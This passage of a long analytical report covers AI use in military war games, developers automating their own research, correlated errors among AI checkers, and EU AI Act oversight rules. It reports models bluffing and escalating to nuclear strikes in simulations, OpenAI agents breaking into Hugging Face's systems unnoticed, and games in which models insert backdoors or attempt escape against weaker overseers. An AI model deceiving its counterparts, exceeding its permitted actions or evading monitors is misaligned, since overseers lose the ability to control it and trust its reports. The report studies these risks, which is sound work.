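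There is less evidence about larger plans. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at the US Army War College as reason to doubt that language models are yet suitable for planning whole campaigns. An AI-assisted war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025 went better, according to an article quoted in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026). The AI reportedly sped up the game and helped inexperienced planners apply military doctrine.

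That article proposes making AI war games the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year, and teaching officers to check and override the results. Delaporte warns that less experienced users are particularly prone to automation bias. The college would benefit from keeping some exercises without AI, so that officers still learn to recognise a bad plan.

### How language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises

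A plan can be tactically valid and still turn a small conflict into a large one. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries in a simulation. All five models they tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The simulation was fairly simple, and the models are now out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied newer models in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

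On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent did not know this was an accident.

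Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games, and the models also often used nuclear weapons. Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear strikes (strikes with smaller weapons, usually on military targets) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into it. Since 86% of games included an accident, some of the tactical strikes may have been accidental too.

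The models also never chose any of the eight concession options, even the smallest, when they were losing or at any other time. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of their choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75% when it had a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios.

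Payne measured deception by comparing what a model announced with what it did. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and at the highest levels 60%. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and wrote in one private assessment, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

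In one game, GPT-5.2 chose restrained actions for 18 turns and then a large nuclear campaign, which an accident escalated into all-out war. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

These private explanations may have little to do with how the models reached their choices. The gaps between what the models announced and what they did are firmer evidence, because Payne could measure them without relying on those explanations.

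### From playing a leader to advising one

The prompts probably account for some of this behaviour. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been following its assigned role. Some scenarios also told a model that its opportunity might never come again. The models had to give a public announcement and a private action on every turn, which made bluffing an obvious tactic. The experiment also did not test whether a model would deceive the officer it works for, which is very different from bluffing an enemy in a game.

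The effect of the deadlines is more worrying, because real military orders have deadlines. A staff might test a model on a slow crisis, find it cautious, and then get much more aggressive advice when they have six days to reach an island. Payne recommends testing models with different time limits as well as in different scenarios, which seems right and would take little extra work.

The models had no human advisers either. A single model made each decision, and the game carried it out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers argued for 43 hours in recorded meetings, and he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of them wanted. A staff can reject an AI's reckless suggestion in the same way if it has enough time and somebody is willing to object. Simulated advisers may not be an adequate replacement. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had language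 models simulate a team's discussion, and the simulated members agreed far too easily.

That study also compared the models with people, which Payne's did not. It gave national security experts and language models a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many broad choices, but according to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to the wording of the scenario. Payne considers the use of nuclear weapons by the models in his own study remarkably high by historical standards. Comparing models with real leaders is less informative than comparing them with human players, because leaders know that people will die, while human players may also take risks in a game that they would never take in office.

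Other results suggest that language models do not always escalate. In nearly 32,000 decisions in an earlier series of games by Payne and Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when opponents took advantage of them. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly when it had no deadline. Behavior depends on both the model and the situation, so a result for Claude Sonnet 4 in one scenario is weak evidence about a newer model in another.

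A model that briefs a commander also has a different job from one that plays a leader. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit. The chatbot proposes options including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which the analyst can send to a commander for approval. This is much safer than letting the model decide, because the commander can reject every option.

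But a model can also influence a decision by leaving options out. A commander would notice a recommendation to start a nuclear war, but she might not notice that none of her options involved withdrawing or offering a concession. Payne's models could have chosen such options but never did, so a similar model might not suggest them. A model's wording can also affect the decision. GPT-5.2 described its large nuclear campaign as "strictly limited" to military targets, and a commander who read only that summary might approve something much bigger than she expected.

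A more direct test would have models and human staffs write options for the same crisis, then have experienced officers judge the options without knowing who wrote which. The researchers could vary the deadline and count how often models and staffs offered a way to de-escalate. DASH compared plans written by people and AI without measuring escalation, and the models in Payne's study of escalation were not advising a commander.

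Payne's results apply more directly to the war game that ranks the plans, because a model may play the enemy's leader there. GPT-5.2, playing without a deadline, would probably hold back, so bold plans would score well. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the same plans might lead to nuclear strikes. The ranking would then depend on which model someone chose, and the commander might not know about that choice.

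A staff can check for this by repeating the war game with several different models playing the enemy, and at least once with a person in that role. People and AI agents already play together in some games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game with six human players. If the best plan changes whenever the enemy player does, the staff should tell the commander before she chooses.

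## AI developers: AI systems that build and check AI systems

Banks, government departments and military staffs get their AI models from a handful of companies. A military staff can try several models in a war game, but it has to trust that the developers built and tested them properly. Developers now delegate much of this building and testing to their own models, so they have the same difficulty as their customers in finding an AI system's mistakes.

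### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to the shared code it runs) in May. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

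Anthropic counted the lines of production code that it could trace to Claude. Claude's true share may be higher, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the other lines. But the count doesn't show who made the decisions, since an engineer might have specified every detail of a program or typed one sentence and left the rest to Claude.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to this, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than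 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but Anthropic found no area in which it worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. For example, a model might credit Claude with a task that an engineer had rescued in an unrecorded conversation. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. The rise since February is probably too large to be entirely due to rating errors, but the exact figure of 26% is less certain.

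OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's milestone describes what a system can do, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which is the index's estimate of how much of the company's work Claude did.

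### Eight times the code, less than twice the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In March, the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

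METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is sceptical of such polls. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar surveys. Anthropic was more cautious than its staff in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

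An eightfold increase in code can come with a much smaller increase in research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 50/8 = 56.25 hours, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck.

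Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the same eightfold figure. Using standard economic assumptions, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the speed of a company's research, because experiments also have to wait for computers.

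More code means more reviewing, however fast the research is going. If Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code, people must review it much faster, review a smaller share of it, or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

### Where people still decide

At Anthropic, people choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but Claude does much of the checking. An automatic Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code and looks for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Claude also judges whether Claude Code has succeeded at a task. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

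Anthropic has also begun to test whether Claude could make some of the decisions that people still make. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and prompted various models to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, better in 64% of cases.

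In these cases the researcher had chosen badly, so their choice was easier to beat than usual. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been good, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge does not simply favour other AI models, and it also shows that the researchers' better decisions were still hard to improve on.

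People can lose track of work they only direct. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two remarks, but they fit what Bainbridge would have expected from operators who take over only when the automatic system fails.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts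 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one transcript in one or two million through this route. They can read 50 cases properly, which they could not do with 100,000, but they will see only the kinds of problem that the monitors recognise. The low blocking rate, like the high approval rate in Claude Code, doesn't show how good the checking is.

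Reading a random sample of transcripts would help show what the monitors miss, but the sample would need to be large. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a problem that the monitors can't detect, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including such a transcript, while a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

OpenAI's monitoring failed in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It had the authority to stop the agents throughout the attack but did not know what they were doing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*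 that OpenAI paused some of its model training afterwards.

### What happened to code review when output doubled

A company outside the AI industry gave researchers more detailed access to its records. It sells software to businesses, has several hundred engineers and other development staff, and pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

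*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests a month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. A developer's output rose by only about 12% at first, and most of the gain came after months of use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

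The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

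The number of pull requests with no human review rose more than the percentage did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but they could not keep up with the increase.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI adoption, so other companies should expect smaller gains. The company's target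 counted merged pull requests, so managers could see output doubling without seeing the decline in human review.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which people use AI than with how reviewers treat AI code. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

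*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although reviewers would normally want to look more closely at a newcomer's work.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to take the review seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. At the software company, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The greater concern is the growing number of changes that people never review.

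AI reviewers can read all of those changes, but they also create work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the extra workload from AI-written code.

### What a second AI checker adds

AI review could replace some of the missing human review if the reviewing model catches the errors that the writing model makes. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of all errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are unrelated. If *r* is 1, both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is:

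*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. If the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4%. The second checker then catches only 36% of the errors that the first one missed, even though it catches 90% of all errors.

A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful if its misses are more independent of the first checker's. Suppose a human accountant misses 30% of errors, but her misses are unrelated to the AI checker's. Together they would miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of errors, which is less than half as many as the two AI checkers miss. In practice, an accountant and an AI system would probably both struggle with some of the same difficult entries, so their misses wouldn't be fully independent.

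Estimating *r* for real models is harder. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals *r* in the formula. The paper's own measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how much probability they assign to each.

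A study of 130 models on multiple-choice tests found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers don't know exactly why. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become more accurate but less independent, and the loss of independence could cancel out part of the gain in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the official answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly (51% against 41%). Developers should therefore not rely on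 a close relative of a model to mark its answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one test, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula, but it does mean that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks.

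*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a newer paper with similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since a majority vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

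Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are simpler than reviewing a program or a set of accounts. A reviewer that can run the program or open the original invoice has evidence that the first model may not have used, so its errors should overlap less with the first model's. If the reviewer reads only the first model's summary, their errors could overlap more, as when Claudius's AI manager relied on Claudius for information about the shop.

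### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A model might also hide something on purpose, and the model checking it might be less capable. Many developers hope to use trusted models to oversee newer and stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it.

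In the game closest to code review, one model adds a backdoor (a hidden fault that appears only with a particular input) to a working program, and another model inspects the code. In a second game, a model judges a debate between two others that argue for different answers. The other two games are Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer.

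The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. They also considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so a chain of five checks that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time.

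For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated the following chances of successful oversight:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

No developer should be happy with a safeguard that works a tenth of the time, or even half. However, these figures come from a mathematical model fitted to the results of fairly simple games. People would often find the backdoors obvious, and a model that plays at escaping might not be able to escape in reality. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide their backdoors any better.

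The games differed greatly, so developers could look for other set-ups that favour the overseer as debate does. As models became more capable, they got better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge when they were debaters. This result assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, and capable models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and estimated that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. This is encouraging because the bugs had already got past some very good engineers. The estimate doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

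A weaker model can also teach a stronger one. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, small models trained for a task were right about 79% of the time. Larger models started at about 75% and reached about 82.5% after training on the small models' answers, mistakes included. They improved more when the two models had different strengths, which is another reason to value independence between models.

In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents look for better ways of doing this kind of training. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that got 65% would close a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work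 and about $18,000 of computing.

This impressive result suggests that AI could help oversee AI. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when they have a score for how well each one works, but nobody has a reliable score for whether a model will behave honestly when unobserved.

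### How one flaw could reach a bank, a regulator and a military staff

Institutions that use the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer instead interviewed the top quarter as ranked by a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Not all of this was error, because careful human recruiters would also have agreed about the weakest applicants. But an applicant whom the models underrated had little chance of finding an employer who disagreed.

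Something similar could happen across very different institutions. In early 2026 Goldman Sachs was using Claude in its accounting department and the US military was using it in Maven, while the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Gemini. Suppose a bank, a transport regulator and a military headquarters all use the same model, and it has a small flaw. It treats the date someone last edited a record as the date someone last checked its facts.

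The developer's tests might not reveal this. If an earlier version of the model wrote the test records, it might have given each record the same date for both events, so a model that confused the two events would still pass. An AI reviewer with the same flaw would find nothing wrong with the tests. Reading a date would not trigger the monitors, because it is not a dangerous action.

A finance employee at the bank asks the model to write a tool that warns the treasury about unverified supplier accounts. The tool treats one supplier's bank details as newly verified because a clerk corrected the supplier's postcode yesterday, although nobody has checked the bank details for three years. The treasury pays $80,000 into an account the supplier no longer controls.

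At the regulator, the model describes brake-failure figures as current because an analyst reformatted the file last month. The figures are from 2014, before most trucks had the type of brake the rule covers. At the military headquarters, the model lists a neighbouring country's airfields as available. An officer corrected the spelling of their names last week, but nobody has asked the neighbour for permission since its government changed.

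At each institution, a second AI system running on the same model checks and passes the work, and the person who approves it sees a recently dated report that lists no problems. Even when the errors come to light, the bank will probably blame its clerk, the regulator its analyst and the headquarters its officer, and nobody will see all three cases.

Accountants, lawyers and military officers misread dates too, but thousands of them don't start doing it on the same day, as copies of an AI system can after a software update. Because they trained in different places under different people, a colleague also has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

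Real institutions are less uniform than those in the example. They give models different instructions, data and tools, and a bank's procedures might require a phone call to the supplier regardless of the software's output. The Pentagon has also signed up several AI suppliers. Using models from different developers should help, but the research on correlated errors suggests it helps less than one would expect from the number of suppliers.

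One advantage of a shared flaw is that the developer can fix it for everyone at once. To do this, the developer needs institutions to report errors they might prefer to keep private. It must then recognise that a misdirected payment, an outdated statistic and an unavailable airfield have the same cause.

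## Human oversight: what the law requires and what people manage to do

In the example of the misread dates, people at the bank, the regulator and the military headquarters approved the work. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, requires more than approval for some AI systems. It is unusually specific about what an overseer must be able to do, but it covers few of the uses described so far. Experiments also suggest that trained professionals miss many of an AI system's mistakes.

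### What Article 14 requires

The Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

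- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

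Article 14 mostly requires that overseers have information and the technical means to intervene. Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A bank could give a well-trained loan officer a clear display, an override button and 300 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each. A regulator might decide that this was not effective oversight, but would have to base that argument on the articles' general wording.

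The duty concerning automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it is hard to enforce, and that the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias by concentrating on providers. A provider can put a warning on the loan officer's screen but can't reduce the number of applications the bank sends her. The July amendments also softened a related duty, so that companies that once had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI must now support it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

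### Which of the four functions the Act covers

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because their purpose is listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, so an unlisted use does not count as high-risk merely because it is important.

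| Function | Covered | Apparently not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | Credit scoring of individuals; pricing their life and health insurance | Bookkeeping, treasury payments, credit checks on companies |
| Business | Hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers | Strategy, prices, choice of suppliers |
| Lawmaking and government | Helping judges apply the law; deciding who gets essential public benefits | Drafting bills and regulations |
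| Military | Nothing used exclusively for military purposes | Targeting, supplies, war planning |

The Act therefore covers an AI system that helps refuse someone a €5,000 loan, but apparently not an agent that moves €5 million of a company's own cash. The draft guidelines even place a check of the owner's personal credit to back a company loan outside the list, because the company is the main beneficiary.

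In business, the Act protects workers more than it protects the company. Mona, the agent that manages a café in Stockholm, would be doing high-risk work if it decided which barista to dismiss, but not when it ordered 120 eggs. A decision to close the café would presumably count as strategy and so not be high-risk, even though every barista would lose their job. The workers might argue that it was also a decision to end their contracts, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly settle the point.

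The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts and elections, listing systems that draft judgments as high-risk and systems that track politicians' legislative proposals as not high-risk. None of the examples concerns drafting a bill. An AI system that decides whether a family qualifies for essential benefits is high-risk, but one that drafts the rule on which families qualify appears not to be, although its mistakes could affect many more families.

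Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reason, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, is that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so if an army's planning software also helped a civilian agency after a flood, the Act could apply to that use. The software would be high-risk only if that use was on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which is excluded, can be hard to distinguish from public security, which is not.

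Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Article 6 does exempt systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Software that sorts court claims by subject could be exempt, but not if it also recommended which claims to admit. A bank couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a credit decision among five agents and calling each one's work preparatory, because the guidelines treat linked agents as a single system. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

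AI systems outside the list are still subject to other laws. Companies must follow accounting laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, directors have duties to their companies, and the Pentagon restricts autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. This would have mattered to the candidates Luna interviewed if its shop had been in Europe.

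EU data protection law already gives people some protection against decisions made only by a computer. In a 2023 case before the Court of Justice, the German credit agency Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. So an institution can't necessarily avoid this law by having someone approve the result without checking it.

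### When the rules begin

Article 14 is not yet binding because the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect more time, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

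Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for ten years without complying, as long as it made no significant design changes. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

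### Checks on AI developers in the United States

Illinois's 2026 audit law concerns outside checks on AI developers. California's SB 813, as first written in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Supervising auditors would be useful, because an auditor who needs a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Under SB 813's original terms, a lenient auditor could also have weakened the legal claims of people the model harmed.

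In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Auditing a developer is different from overseeing the institution that uses its model. A good auditor might discover that a model confuses the date someone edited a record with the date someone checked it. But even a perfect audit of Anthropic or Palantir would not have revealed that an analyst's note about the school in Minab was in a system not connected to the targeting database. Finding that required examining how Central Command worked, which would probably not have revealed a flaw inside the model. Institutions need both kinds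 of check, but most of the American measures concern the developer.

### How often professionals catch an AI's mistakes

Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". The best experiments support him, though most come from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced group chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

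Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary advice and scored 84.9%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%. If the whole difference of 11.6 points came from those three cases, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial was small, but it gives reason to doubt that the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will achieve much by itself.

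Better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Bainbridge predicted a similar effect for reliable machines, and here it occurred in ordinary office work.

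In an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, however, participants followed advice no more readily when it was attributed to an algorithm than when the same advice was attributed to a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm and wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, which may have made the civil servants more cautious. The result also suggests that part of the problem is deference to advice in general, which replacing the AI with a human adviser would not fix.

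All of these experiments put the mistakes in front of the participants, who had a limited number of cases and knew they were being studied. A tired accountant reading her 200th invoice of the day might do worse, but she can open the original contract or phone the supplier, which the radiologists and doctors could not do.

### What happens to skills

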